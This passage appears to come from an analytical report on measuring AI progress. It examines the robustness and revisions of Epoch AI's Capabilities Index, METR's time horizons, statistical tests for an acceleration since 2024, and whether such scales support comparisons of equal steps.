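The two methods give similar results. The paper lists abilities for 17 well-known models, which can be converted to the ECI scale by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 130 and GPT-5 to 150. One unit in the paper then equals 23.8 ECI points, and the other 15 models fall within 2.4 points of their scores in a table that Epoch AI published in September 2026, with an average difference of 0.9. But both methods use many of the same benchmark results, so their agreement doesn't show that those results are sound.

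### How well the results hold up

In one of several robustness tests, *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* dropped a random part of the benchmarks, refitted the model and recalculated how fast the frontier was rising. Over 100 repetitions, the median pace was within 2% of the original estimate. In 95% of the repetitions, it was between 22% slower and 16% faster. The trend therefore doesn't depend on any single benchmark, but two analysts who each chose a reasonable subset could still disagree noticeably about the pace.

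The main analysis starts in 2023 because few earlier models have enough scores. Adding the roughly 100 earlier scores lowered the estimated pace of progress by 24%. Changing the benchmark that fixes the scale made little difference. Lowering the minimum number of scores per model also left most estimated abilities similar but produced more outliers.

Another test replaced the S-curve with a straight line that stops at 0 and 100%. The straight line explained 86.8% of the variation in scores and the S-curve 86.4%, and they did about equally well at predicting scores left out of the fit. The data therefore don't show which shape is right, though the choice affects how far apart two models are on the index.

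The researchers also looked for signs that developers had tuned their models to popular tests. They compared nine recent benchmarks for which a leading developer had published results with ten for which none had. Models appeared 0.12 units more capable on the benchmarks with published results, or about two and a half months of progress at the pace estimated in the paper. Random splits of the benchmarks often produced similar gaps, with an average *p*-value of 0.22. With so few benchmarks, however, the test could easily miss a moderate effect.

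### Testing whether the index can detect an acceleration

The researchers used simulated data, in which they knew the correct answer, to check whether the index would show progress speeding up. In the basic version, the ability of new models rose at a constant rate until 2027 and at twice that rate afterward, while new benchmarks kept getting harder at the same pace as before. Each simulated model took a random quarter of the benchmarks, and only scores between 5% and 95% counted.

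They fitted the index to these scores and then drew two straight lines through the frontier, using a program to choose where the lines met. If the later line was steep enough compared with the earlier one, the method counted this as an acceleration. With moderate noise, it detected the doubled pace within two to three months. Increasing the noise from half the normal level to four times that level made detection take about four times as long.

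In simulations with steady progress, the method also falsely reported an acceleration 38% of the time on average, and between 14% and 54% depending on the noise and the length of the series. If there were a 10% chance of a real acceleration in a given period, and the method never missed one, only about 23% of its alarms would be real. The researchers recommend using it to flag periods for further study, alongside other evidence.

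An acceleration is probably harder to detect in real data than in the simulation. The simulated scores came from the same curve that the researchers then fitted, and the simulation assigned benchmarks to models at random, whereas developers often choose which results to publish. Epoch AI also notes that a real acceleration might be gradual instead of starting at one sharp breakpoint.

In the real scores from 2023 onwards, the same method placed a break in spring 2024. Progress was 1.95 times as fast afterwards, just below the paper's threshold of 2 for an acceleration. Adding the earlier models reduced the ratio to about 1.7. Given the false-alarm rate, it matters little whether the ratio is just above or just below 2.

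#### Anthropic's version

Anthropic maintains its own version of the index. According to a page of notes titled *Epoch AI*, the company took Epoch's code and added its own tests. Its index covers about 300 models, mostly from Epoch's public data, and hundreds of benchmarks, most of them internal. The internal and public results have little overlap, so Anthropic's scores are not directly comparable with Epoch's.

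Internal benchmarks can help at the frontier, where public ones are often too easy. But as with any link between suites, if only a few models have been run on both kinds of benchmark, errors in those models' scores affect where all the internal benchmarks fall on the scale. Outsiders also can't refit the index without the internal results.

In its system card for Claude Mythos Preview, a report on the model's abilities and risks, Anthropic compared the slope of its index before and after a breakpoint. The index rose faster after the breakpoint wherever Anthropic placed it, but the later slope ranged from 1.86 to 4.28 times the earlier one, depending on the placement.

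Epoch's public scores show why such ratios can vary so much. One straight line could run from GPT-4 in March 2023 to a breakpoint, and a second from there to Claude Fable 5 in June 2026. The second line is 1.4 times as steep as the first if the breakpoint is OpenAI's o1 in December 2024, but about 48 times as steep if it is Claude 3 Opus in February 2024, because Claude 3 Opus scored only 0.3 points higher than GPT-4. Lines fitted through all the frontier models would vary less than lines through two points. But any such ratio is unreliable when the earlier slope is close to zero, because a small error in that slope can then change the ratio greatly.

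### How new data revise old scores

A new result can revise older models' scores by changing the estimated difficulty of a benchmark. Suppose a new model scores 60% on a benchmark where its predicted score was 80%. Refitting the index can lower the model's estimated ability, raise the benchmark's estimated difficulty, or both. If the estimated difficulty rises, older models' scores on that benchmark indicate higher ability than before. A model whose ability estimate gets a tenth of its weight from that benchmark would gain about 0.1 ECI points for each point of added difficulty.

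Because the scores of Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5 are fixed, revising the estimates for these two models can also change scores across the whole scale. If new data reduced the estimated distance between them by 5%, the program would have to stretch the scale to keep them 20 points apart. A model at 160 would then move to 161.6, even if its own estimated ability had not changed.

Comparing two of Epoch AI's tables shows how large the revisions have been. The newest models in the earlier table came out in September 2025, and the later table dates from September 2026. The earlier table lists many reasoning models separately for each setting, while the later one gives each model one combined score, so the comparison below uses only models with a single entry in both tables.

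| Model | Earlier table | September 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-13B | 99.94 | 93.91 | −6.03 |
| Llama 2-70B | 116.83 | 113.57 | −3.26 |
| GPT-4 (March 2023) | 125.69 | 126.19 | +0.50 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 126.74 | 126.51 | −0.23 |
| Kimi K2 (July 2025) | 134.87 | 140.58 | +5.71 |
| GPT-4.5 | 136.49 | 137.63 | +1.14 |
| Grok 4 | 145.90 | 146.91 | +1.01 |

These changes combine the effects of new results for the seven models, new results for other models, and any changes to the benchmarks and fitting method. Of the seven, only Kimi K2 had an earlier score outside its later 90% interval (137.4 to 142.4).

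Long trends changed little. The gap between GPT-4 and GPT-5 shrank by 2%, from 24.3 points to 23.8. Small gaps between models are much less stable. For example, Claude 3 Opus's lead over GPT-4 fell from 1.05 points to 0.32. Anyone quoting an ECI score should therefore record the date of the table, and anyone comparing two models should take both scores from the same table.

The ECI's list of benchmarks has grown slowly. The earlier table used 1,123 results for 147 models on 39 benchmarks, and Epoch AI's *Overview* gave the number as 41 in June 2026. Over a similar period, Artificial Analysis replaced or revised nearly everything in its Intelligence Index. Epoch AI can keep saturated benchmarks in the ECI because they have little effect on the scores of strong models and still help to place weaker ones. It does need to add new, harder benchmarks, but it leaves out tests that produce Elo ratings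 because the formula requires scores between 0 and 1.

### Why the newest models are the least certain

In Epoch AI's September 2026 table, scores are most precise for models near GPT-5, and the intervals get wider for older and newer models.

| Model | Release | ECI | 90% interval | Width |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 126.2 | 120.8 to 130.1 | 9.3 |
| GPT-5.1 | November 2025 | 149.6 | 148.6 to 150.8 | 2.3 |
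| GPT-5.4 | March 2026 | 156.5 | 154.6 to 158.4 | 3.7 |
| GPT-5.5 | April 2026 | 158.7 | 156.4 to 161.5 | 5.0 |
| Claude Fable 5 | June 2026 | 162.5 | 159.3 to 165.8 | 6.4 |

One reason is that few benchmarks are hard enough for the latest models. A model with an ECI of 162 should score 97% on ARC-AGI, which is close to saturation. If most benchmarks are like this, a model's ECI depends on the few that are still hard for it, so noise in those few affects the ECI more.

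Difficulty estimates are least certain for the hardest benchmarks. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* suggests that the index probably overestimates how difficult these benchmarks are, because most models tested so far score near zero on them. When stronger models score higher, Epoch gets a better estimate of a benchmark's difficulty, which can change the estimated abilities of every model tested on it.

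The fixed points add to the uncertainty at the frontier. GPT-5 has no interval, so any error in its estimated position shifts other models' scores instead. A one-point error would shift a model halfway between the two fixed points by half a point and a model at 162 by 1.6 points. Using a newer model as the upper fixed point would make the intervals at the frontier look narrower without adding any information.

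A record set by a small margin is unreliable when the scores have wide intervals. Claude Fable 5 took the lead from GPT-5.5 Pro by scoring 162.5 against 161.7, but each model's interval was about 6 points wide. The gap between them is probably known more precisely than either score, because the two models share some of the uncertainty, such as errors in the scale or in the difficulty of a benchmark that both were tested on. Even so, a 0.8-point gap is weak evidence that one model is more capable than the other.

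The rule about scores between 0.1 and 0.9 could eventually leave some strong models with no ECI at all. A model that scored above 90% on all but three of its benchmarks would not get one until it took another test and scored within that range.

### Does one ability explain the scores?

The ECI gives each model one number for ability, which works best if models that do well on one benchmark also do well on the others, as they usually do. For pairs of benchmarks with enough models in common, Epoch AI found a median rank correlation of 0.73, where 1 means that both benchmarks rank the models identically. The median was between 0.68 and 0.79 whether or not the two benchmarks were in the same category, such as mathematics or coding.

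The ECI's correlations with the individual benchmarks range from 0.46 to 0.96, with a median of 0.90. The high median is weaker evidence than it seems, because those benchmarks are among the inputs to the index.

#### General capability and "Claudiness"

Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* uses principal component analysis, which finds the weighted sums of benchmark scores that capture the most variation between models. The first such sum, or component, captured about half of the variation. It gave similar positive weights to benchmarks in science, mathematics and coding, so it resembles a measure of general capability.

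The next component was much smaller and only just distinguishable from what random data would produce. Models scored high on it if they did well at agentic tasks, such as operating a computer, but poorly at vision and advanced mathematics. The five highest-scoring models were all versions of Anthropic's Claude, hence the name "Claudiness". GPT-5 and two versions of GPT-4o were among the five lowest.

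The analysis required a complete table of scores, so Epoch filled the gaps with estimates based on the five most similar models. This probably makes the data look more orderly than they are, because an estimated score can't reveal an unexpected strength or weakness. However, *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, which did not fill in missing scores, found a similar pattern. Claude models did better on SWE-bench Verified than their single ability estimates predicted, and worse on GeoBench, a test of recognising places from images. Google's Gemini models tended to do the opposite.

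Epoch offers two explanations for the large general component. In a "deep" world, one underlying ability governs many tasks, so improving it makes a model better at everything. In a "contingent" world, the abilities are separate, but developers work on all of them because customers want models that do many things. In both worlds, benchmark scores rise together. Epoch treats Claudiness as slight evidence for the contingent explanation, since Anthropic's focus on agentic coding did not bring exceptional results in advanced mathematics.

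#### Correlations that come from time

Scores can also correlate strongly just because the models come from different years. Suppose two skills are completely unrelated among models released in the same year, with a standard deviation of 5 points each. If both skills rise by 10 points a year over five yearly generations, their correlation across all the models is

200 / (200 + 25) = 0.89

where 200 is the variance between years and 25 is the variance within a year. An analysis of all the models would find one dominant ability, while an analysis of any single year would find two unrelated ones.

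Epoch AI similarly notes that, in its own correlations, benchmarks that cover many years tend to correlate more strongly with each other, because models released far apart rank in much the same order on almost any benchmark. A strong general component therefore shows that AI models have improved broadly, but it doesn't show that different skills must keep improving together.

No single scale of ability and difficulty can fit both people and many AI models. Most people do almost perfectly on abstract puzzles like those in ARC-AGI but little better than guessing on the graduate-level science questions in GPQA Diamond, while many models show the reverse. A single scale would have to rank the puzzles as easier than the science questions for people and harder for the models.

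#### Estimating four abilities

An independent extension of the ECI, published in 2026, deals with this by estimating four abilities for each model and for several levels of human expertise. Each benchmark has its own weights for the four abilities, and strength in one can make up for weakness in another. The abilities correspond roughly to abstract puzzles, scientific knowledge, agentic work and older question-answering tests. This version predicted left-out scores much better than an index with one ability, but part of the improvement probably comes from including people, whose strengths differ greatly from those of AI models.

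The extra detail requires more data than exist. Only 6% of the possible scores were available, and without further assumptions, repeated runs of the program produced different sets of abilities. The researchers required human experts to be at least as good as less skilled people at everything, and assumed that new releases in a model family usually improve on earlier ones. Even with these assumptions, four of the ten final runs reached a different solution, which placed the human groups and some older models differently on the agentic scale.

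The limits of the data are clearest for the ability measured by the older question-answering tests. Nobody had run frontier models on the eight benchmarks that best define this ability, so the newest models' scores for it came mainly from the program's assumptions. The assumption that new releases usually improve would by itself tend to produce a rising trend in those scores.

Epoch AI takes a simpler approach and publishes separate indices for mathematics, software engineering and cybersecurity alongside the general one. According to Epoch, a model with a mathematics score of 160 and a general score of 155 does as well on mathematics benchmarks as a typical model with a general score of 160. These indices can show a model's relative strengths, but Epoch scales each one to the same level as the general index, so similar scores in mathematics and software engineering don't show that AI models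 are equally capable in both fields.

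## Whether the measures agree on how fast AI is improving

A change in the pace of improvement that appears in only one index may come from how that index works. A change is more convincing if measures with different tasks and formulas show it at about the same time. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, publishes a very different measure from the ECI, called the time horizon, which expresses capability in human working time instead of points.

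### How the time horizon works

A model's time horizon is the length of task that it completes half the time, where length means the time a skilled person needs. METR has people do a set of tasks, mostly in software, and records how long they take. It then runs a model on the same tasks and fits a curve to the model's successes and failures:

chance of success = 1 / (1 + exp(−β(ln *h* − ln *t*)))

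Here *t* is the time a human takes to complete a task, *h* is the model's horizon (the task length at which it has a 50% chance of success), and β sets how quickly that chance falls as tasks get longer. For example, a model with a horizon of 60 minutes and a β of 0.86 would have an 80% chance of completing a 12-minute task and a 20% chance of completing a five-hour one.

METR's curve has the same shape as the ECI's, but METR bases task difficulty on human performance, whereas the ECI infers it from models' scores. Adding a new model therefore can't change METR's difficulty values for old tasks. It can't change other models' horizons either, because METR fits a separate curve for each model.

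Horizons have grown roughly exponentially, so METR reports the pace as a doubling time. Its first estimate, for 2019 to 2025, was about seven months.

### How the choice of tasks changes the horizon

Two tasks that each take a person an hour can differ greatly in difficulty for a model, so a horizon depends on which tasks of each length are in the suite. In January 2026, METR changed its suite and the software that runs the tests. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, version 1.1 has more tasks than version 1.0 but uses the same method.

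The table shows how this changed the values for four models, even though the models were the same. The old values are from Epoch AI, and the new ones are from METR (2026).

| Model | Release | Horizon on version 1.0 | Horizon on version 1.1 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 5.4 minutes | 3.5 minutes | −35% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 56 minutes | 60 minutes | +7% |
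| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 137 minutes | 214 minutes | +56% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 289 minutes | 320 minutes | +11% |

The growth from GPT-4 to GPT-5 corresponds to a doubling time of 187 days on the old suite and 148 days on the new one. From GPT-5 to Claude Opus 4.5, growth is slower on the new suite, with a doubling time of 188 days compared with 102 on the old one. A doubling time based on two models released a few months apart is unreliable.

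The long-term trend changed much less. METR found a doubling time of 196 days since 2019 with both versions, partly because it did not rerun GPT-2, GPT-3 or GPT-3.5 and used their old values in both trends. The points also fit a straight line slightly less well than before. For the period since 2024, METR's doubling time was 89 days. The horizon grows 17-fold in a year at that rate, compared with 3.6-fold at a doubling time of 196 days.

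In March 2026 METR corrected a flaw in its modelling, which lowered the horizons of recent models by up to 20%. A 20% cut is about a third of a doubling, or about a month of progress at the faster rate. If it affected only the end of a series that runs from early 2024 to late 2025, it would lengthen the doubling time from 89 days to about 93, a smaller effect than the change of suite had.

The lack of long tasks is a more serious limit. Only five of the 228 tasks in version 1.1 take people 16 hours or more, so solving one more or one fewer changes a model's success rate at that length by 20 percentage points. METR considers horizons above 16 hours unreliable with this suite. In May 2026 it put an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more, without a firm upper figure. Estimates were already imprecise on the old suite, where the confidence interval for Claude Opus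 4.5 ran from under two hours to more than 20.

The time horizon is therefore a good check on the ECI up to 2025, but a poor one for frontier models since spring 2026.

### Epoch AI's test for an acceleration

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) applies the same test to four measures, with data from 2022 or later.

| Measure | What goes into it |
|---|---|
| ECI | Average scores on whole benchmarks, extended back to March 2022 with a result for GPT-3.5 |
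| Time horizon | METR's version 1.1 horizons, converted to logarithms |
| Mathematics index | Answers to individual questions from MATH Level 5, FrontierMath, OTIS Mock AIME and MathArena |
| WeirdML index | Results on individual tasks in the second version of WeirdML |

Epoch built the last two for the study, using the same kind of statistical model as for the ECI. The logarithm of the time horizon follows a straight line when the horizon grows exponentially, so an acceleration in that series means that the doubling time is getting shorter.

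The study fits eight curves to each measure. In the formulas, *y* is the score, *t* is the number of years since the first observation, and the other letters are fitted constants.

| Curve | Formula or description |
|---|---|
| Single line | *y* = *a* + *bt* |
| Reasoning split | Separate lines for reasoning and non-reasoning models |
| Piecewise line | One line, or two that meet at a breakpoint |
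| Line with a logarithmic term | *y* = *a* + *t*(*b* + *c* ln *t*) |
| Quadratic | *y* = *a* + *bt* + *ct*² |
| Power law | *y* = *a* + *b*(*t* + *t*₀)^*p*, with *p* above 1 |
| Exponential | *y* = *a* + *b* exp(*ct*) |
| Hyperbolic | *y* = *a* + *b*/(*t*₀ − *t*) |

Reasoning models write out a long chain of intermediate steps before they answer. OpenAI released the first, o1-preview and o1-mini, in September 2024. The hyperbolic curve is the most extreme of the eight because it rises without limit as the date *t*₀ approaches.

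#### Judging the curves by their predictions

A flexible curve can fit past scores well and still predict badly, so Epoch AI compared the curves by how well they predicted later scores. For the ECI, it first fitted each curve to the data up to June 2024 and predicted the later scores. It then added the next observation, fitted the curves again, and repeated this to the end of the series. It did the same for the other measures, starting from January 2024 for the time horizon, September 2024 for mathematics and January 2025 for WeirdML.

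The forecasts were judged mainly by their typical error on scores from the six months after each cutoff. Epoch chose this period in advance as a compromise between forecasting far enough ahead and having enough data. It also computed errors for the next observation alone and for periods of three, nine and twelve months.

The selection of models could affect the result, so Epoch prepared the data in four ways:

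- only models that set a new record on release
- the numbered main releases of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind
- the best score available on each day
- daily values on straight lines drawn between the records

The last version prevents a burst of releases from looking like a burst of progress. The broad conclusions were the same for all four.

Finally, Epoch tested whether the top-ranked curve depended on a few data points. It left out one observation at a time, or a tenth of the series at a time for daily data, and ranked the curves again. Epoch added another curve to the set of best curves if it beat the original winner in at least 5% of these trials. Epoch describes this as an approximate check, not a formal statistical test.

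#### Three accelerations and one exception

The ECI, the time horizon and the mathematics index all showed strong evidence of an acceleration. The curve that predicted best across the three was the reasoning split, in which reasoning models start at a higher level than non-reasoning ones and then improve two to three times as fast. Several other accelerating curves also did well on each measure, so Epoch AI says it can't determine a precise growth rate. A straight line and a hyperbola that both fit the data today can give very different forecasts for two years from now.

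The reasoning split also benefits from hindsight. Epoch put it on the list after reasoning models had proved important, but a forecaster in June 2024 would have had no reason to draw a separate line for them. The smooth curves did not have this advantage, so their success is supporting evidence that progress sped up.

The cause of the speed-up is less clear. In the same few months, developers began using more computing power to answer each question and more reinforcement learning in training. Epoch's label "reasoning" covers both changes.

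The WeirdML index showed no acceleration, and a single line predicted it best. Epoch suggests that the benchmark's conditions may explain this. A model gets five attempts to submit working code and no external tools, and developers haven't focused recent training on working under such limits. Epoch also had only about a year of WeirdML results from before the first reasoning models, so its analysis could easily have missed a change of pace. The WeirdML result is therefore weak evidence against a general acceleration.

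A stronger reason for caution is that the three measures that show acceleration consist largely of mathematics and programming. Both fields are well suited to reinforcement learning because a computer can check the answers, and developers have deliberately worked on them. Epoch warns that progress may not have sped up as much on tasks whose results are harder to check.

### Published growth rates side by side

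Epoch AI has published two other analyses with specific growth rates. In one, it fitted two joined lines to the ECI frontier from December 2021 to December 2025 and applied a similar method to METR's horizons. In the other, from September 2026, it fitted separate lines to reasoning and non-reasoning models, starting with GPT-4.

| Measure and method | Slower pace | Faster pace | Start of the faster pace | Speed-up |
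|---|---|---|---|---|
| ECI, two joined lines | 8.3 points a year | 15.5 points a year | April 2024 | 1.85 times |
| ECI, split by type of model | 6 points a year | 14 points a year | September 2024 | about 2.2 times |
| Time horizon, two joined lines | – | – | October 2024 | 1.4 times |

Epoch's summary of the first analysis rounds the speed-up to 90%, although the fitted slopes imply 85%. The 40% figure for the time horizon comes from METR's old suite, which shows slower growth between GPT-4 and GPT-5 than the new suite does.

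The two ECI estimates agree well on the faster pace and less well on the slower one. In the first analysis, the slower pace is also more uncertain relative to its size, with a 90% interval of 6 to 11 points a year before the break, compared with 13 to 18 after it. The speed-up depends on both rates and could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3.1 times. The ECI is therefore more reliable for estimating the current pace than for estimating how much the pace has changed.

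The evidence for two lines instead of one is moderate and rests on only 17 record-setting models. Epoch AI used two standard criteria that reward a close fit and penalise extra parameters, and both favoured the two-line model. When Epoch resampled the data 2,000 times, that model did better 90% of the time on one criterion and about 80% on the other. Epoch did not compare it with smooth exponential growth, but the April 2026 report later did. The breakpoint method also often found breaks in simulations where progress was steady, so the success of several different curves in the April report is stronger evidence than this one fit.

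The more recent trend line has passed an early test. Epoch AI used scores available on 1 September 2026, when the record was Claude Fable 5's 162.5 from June. For 3 September, the line gave 165.3, with a 90% interval of 162.0 to 170.8 for a new record. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra that day, and Epoch's page on the model later scored it at 167, within that interval. The test was fairly easy because the previous record was less than three months old, but the result gives no sign that progress on the ECI had slowed.

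### Why the break date and the choice of models matter

The April 2024 break comes five months before o1-preview, the first reasoning model, and the break's 90% interval, March 2023 to August 2024, also ends before that release. This seems to rule out reasoning models as the cause, but the method probably explains part of the gap.

Epoch AI fits separate trend lines to reasoning and non-reasoning models, and the reasoning line starts 4.7 points above the non-reasoning line in September 2024. A fit made of two joined lines can't show a jump, so its steeper line has to start early to reach the higher level in time. Extended backwards, the reasoning line meets the non-reasoning line in February 2024, seven months before any reasoning model existed. A joined fit can therefore make a jump in September look like faster improvement that began in the spring.

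However, non-reasoning models also sped up. Their best ECI score rose by about 3 points a year from GPT-4 in March 2023 to Claude 3.5 Sonnet in June 2024, and by about 11 points a year from then until GPT-4.5 in February 2025. These figures rest on few models with wide intervals, but they suggest that progress was already speeding up for other reasons. Epoch classifies seven named models up to February 2025, and every model after GPT-4.5, as reasoning models, so its slower trend line, for non-reasoning models, includes none released after GPT-4.5.

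#### A pause after GPT-4

The size of the speed-up depends even more on how far back the data go. The scores in the earlier Epoch AI analysis and METR's old time horizons fall into the same three periods.

| Period | ECI frontier | Time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| Up to GPT-4 in March 2023 | 13 points a year | Doubled every 200 days |
| March 2023 to April 2024 | 1.4 points a year | Doubled every 580 days |
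| April 2024 to November 2025 | 17 points a year | Doubled every 117 days |

Each rate measures the change from the best model at the start of a period to the best model at the end. The first period starts with Google's GLaM in December 2021 for the ECI and with GPT-3 in May 2020 for the time horizon. Both measures show rapid progress up to GPT-4, then a year of very little progress, then rapid progress again. Their agreement on this order is good evidence that the pause was real.

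The two measures give different estimates of how much faster AI improved in the latest period than in the first, before the pause. Progress on the ECI was about a quarter faster, while the time horizon grew about 70% faster. If the analysis starts with GPT-4, it compares the latest period only with the pause and finds a much larger speed-up. Anthropic's slope ratios were similarly sensitive to the choice of breakpoint.

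The early ECI scores are too uncertain to establish whether progress has sped up. GLaM scores 109, but its interval runs from 89 to 116. If its score were 116, progress before GPT-4 would have been 8 points a year instead of 13, and the latest pace would be about twice the earlier one. Epoch AI advises caution with all estimates from before 2023.

### Comparing weighted averages with indices

In *Frontier Lag*, Gringras and Salahshoor (2026) looked at academic papers that test language models and measured how far each paper's best model was behind the best one available when the researchers ran their tests. They measured this gap first with the ECI, then with the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index and the Elo rating from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare two models' answers and vote for the better one.

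Three of their findings allow a comparison:

| Finding | ECI | Arena Elo | Artificial Analysis index |
|---|---|---|---|
| The typical paper tests a model behind the frontier | 10.45 points behind | 94 points behind | Yes |
| The gap is widening | 4.1 points a year | 29 points a year | Yes |
| Papers test a weaker model when its own family has a stronger one | 12.63 points weaker | 112 points weaker | No, the typical difference is zero |

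The first two findings depend on how fast the frontier advances, since a faster frontier leaves slow-moving papers further behind. The gap widens on all three measures, though by somewhat different amounts. In a year, it grows by 39% of its typical size on the ECI and by 30% on Arena Elo. Part of this difference may come from coverage, because Arena ratings were available for the models in only 64% of the papers, and Artificial Analysis index scores in only 55%.

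The third finding is little evidence about the pace of progress, even though the measures appear to disagree. Gringras and Salahshoor included only papers whose model had a stronger sibling according to the ECI, so every gap on the ECI had to be above zero. A single pair of models, GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4, makes up 2,588 of the 4,014 cases. Because this is more than half, the median gap on the ECI is the gap between those two. A tie between them on the Artificial Analysis index would be enough to make the median there zero. Gringras and Salahshoor leave the cause open, and mention coarse scores and several models sharing one entry as possibilities.

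Siblings had to come out within 90 days of each other, and the dates used for this pair are exactly 90 days apart. With OpenAI's own release date for GPT-4, the gap is 91 days, so the pair drops out and the median on the ECI falls from 12.63 to 8.54. The median is a poor basis for comparing measures because changing one date by a day moves it this much.

#### The size of the steps

Measures can agree on which models are better but disagree on how much better. Three models from the first half of 2026 have scores on both the ECI and two versions of the Artificial Analysis index, according to Epoch AI and the leaderboard scores compared earlier.

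| Model | Artificial Analysis 4.0 | Artificial Analysis 4.1 | ECI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 64.9 | 60 | 162.5 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 57.2 | 46 | 154.6 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 51.5 | 44 | 149.2 |

The step from Gemini to Fable accounts for 57% of the total distance on version 4.0, a weighted average, and 59% on the ECI, a latent-variable index. On version 4.1, which replaced part of the benchmark suite, it accounts for 88%. In this small sample, replacing those benchmarks changed the share far more than switching between the two kinds of measure did.

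*Frontier Lag* gives a rough idea of the same effect among older models. Gringras and Salahshoor count a paper as far behind if the gap is at least 12 ECI points, and they found that an equally unusual gap on the Artificial Analysis index was 5 points. So among the older models that most papers test, one ECI point corresponds to about 0.4 points on the Artificial Analysis index. Between Gemini 3.1 Pro and Fable 5, it corresponds to 1.0 points on version 4.0 of the index and 1.8 on version 4.1.

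The two sets of papers only partly overlap, so the first figure is approximate. The direction makes sense, though, because an average of hard benchmarks barely separates weak models and strongly separates the best ones. The same series of models will therefore show more acceleration on such an average than on the ECI.

#### What a high correlation can hide

Gringras and Salahshoor found a correlation of 0.934 between the ECI and Arena Elo across 53 models. This supports using either measure to rank models from different years, but it is much weaker evidence about whether the two show progress speeding up or slowing down at the same times.

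Two measures can be highly correlated even if only one of them accelerates because, as with individual benchmarks, a shared rise over time is enough to produce a high correlation. Suppose one measure rises by 10 points a year for four years, from 0 to 40. Another also goes from 0 to 40, but rises by 5 points a year for the first two years and 15 points a year for the next two. The correlation between their yearly values is 0.97. An analyst who wants to compare accelerations therefore has to fit a trend to each measure separately, as Epoch did.

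### How much the measures share

Agreement between two measures is weaker evidence when they share benchmarks. For example, two composites might each average eight benchmarks with equal weights and have four in common. If the benchmarks' errors are independent, the errors of the two composites have a correlation of 0.5. Averaging the composites then reduces the error variance by a quarter, compared with half if they shared no benchmarks.

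Among the four measures in Epoch's April report, the mathematics index and the ECI probably overlap most. Epoch AI took most of the mathematics results from its own collection of benchmark data, which the ECI also uses, and mathematics is one of the five areas the ECI covers. The three accelerating measures therefore provide fewer than three independent pieces of evidence. The ECI also includes WeirdML, so it accelerated even though one of its benchmarks apparently did not.

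The agreement between the ECI and the time horizon is stronger evidence, because METR uses its own suite and bases task difficulty on human performance. The two aren't fully independent, since METR also checked its trend against SWE-bench Verified, which is part of the ECI. Arena Elo is more independent of the ECI, because it comes from people's votes and the ECI excludes all Elo ratings. The Artificial Analysis index's overlap with the ECI changes with each version. AA-Briefcase, for example, is outside the ECI because it too produces an Elo rating.

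Measures can also move together even if they share no tasks. Developers have put much of their effort into programming and mathematics, and the ECI, the time horizon and the Artificial Analysis index all include a lot of one or both. Designers also tend to make new benchmarks slightly too hard for current models, which may make different measures rise at similar rates.

Test conditions are another shared influence. Gringras and Salahshoor point out that when reasoning settings became available, evaluators did not retest all the older models with comparable effort. Those models' scores may therefore be too low, and any measure with this problem would exaggerate the jump to reasoning models. Retesting GPT-4 and its contemporaries with current tools and generous token limits would show the size of the effect for the models that are still available.

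A more independent test would need tasks outside programming and mathematics, with results for models from before and after 2024. Epoch AI says the main limit on its analysis is the shortage of benchmarks that cover such a wide range of models, and that it would like to add some from other fields.

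## Whether equal steps on the scale mean equal progress

Even if every measure showed a speed-up in 2024, AI might not have improved any faster than before. Concluding that it did assumes that a point gained in 2025 represents as much improvement as a point gained in 2023, which only some kinds of scale guarantee.

### Three kinds of scale

The psychologist S. S. Stevens sorted measurement scales into types in 1946, and *Towards Measurement Theory for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) applies his types to AI. A scale's type depends on how freely someone can change the numbers without losing information.

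| Scale | Everyday example | Permitted change to a value *x* | What it can show |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinal | Places in a race | Any change that keeps the order | Who is ahead |
| Interval | Temperature in Celsius | *ax* + *b*, with *a* above 0 | How one difference compares with another |
| Ratio | Weight | *ax*, with *a* above 0 | How many times as much |

If the temperature rises from 10 °C to 20 °C and then to 40 °C, the second rise is twice the first. The same is true in Fahrenheit, where the readings are 50, 68 and 104. But 20 °C isn't twice as hot as 10 °C, because zero is an arbitrary point on both scales.

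To say that progress is accelerating is to compare two differences:

(third score − second score) / (second score − first score)

An interval scale fixes the ratio between two years' gains, but an ordinal scale doesn't. The three invented models have plain means of 46.0, 55.8 and 67.9, so the second year's gain is 24% larger than the first's. It is 51% larger using the squares of the means, 2% larger using their logarithms, and 16% smaller using −1 divided by each mean. All three transformations keep the models in the same order.

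### From a score to an ability

Epoch AI treats the ECI as an interval scale. It says that, in theory, a 10-point jump from 100 to 110 should be as "impressive" as one from 140 to 150, and a change in slope means faster or slower progress. Lewis (2026) disputes this in *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum.

His argument starts with single benchmarks. If one pupil gets 6 out of 10 on a maths test and another gets 4, the first is probably better at maths, but nobody would call her 50% better. The score has to reflect what the test measures, which has to reflect the ability people care about. Loose connections between these are enough to rank two pupils, but showing how much better one is requires nearly exact connections, which exist for sprinting speed but rarely for mental abilities.

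The choice of tasks also stretches some parts of the scale and compresses others. An earlier essay, *AI benchmarking has a Y-axis problem*, uses the example of a 20-point jump on FrontierMath, or 60 of about 300 problems. The jump could mean that the model became much better at mathematics, or that it learned one technique that solves 60 similar problems. The essay also argues that pooling many benchmarks may not cancel such distortions, because designers' choices are often related. Twenty benchmarks with the same trend might provide only as much evidence as three independent ones.

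### Where an index gets its intervals

The size of each step on a latent-variable index depends on the curve its designers assumed when converting scores into abilities. On the ECI's S-curve, a rise from 27% to 50% on a benchmark is about the same gain in ability as a rise from 88% to 95%. On a straight line, the first gain is more than three times the second. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* reports that both shapes fit the available scores about equally well.

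Analysts can choose between curves if they have enough data. Chess rating systems moved from a bell curve to the logistic curve because weaker players won more often than the bell curve predicted. Lewis points out that curves differ most near 0 and 100%, where AI benchmark scores are least informative.

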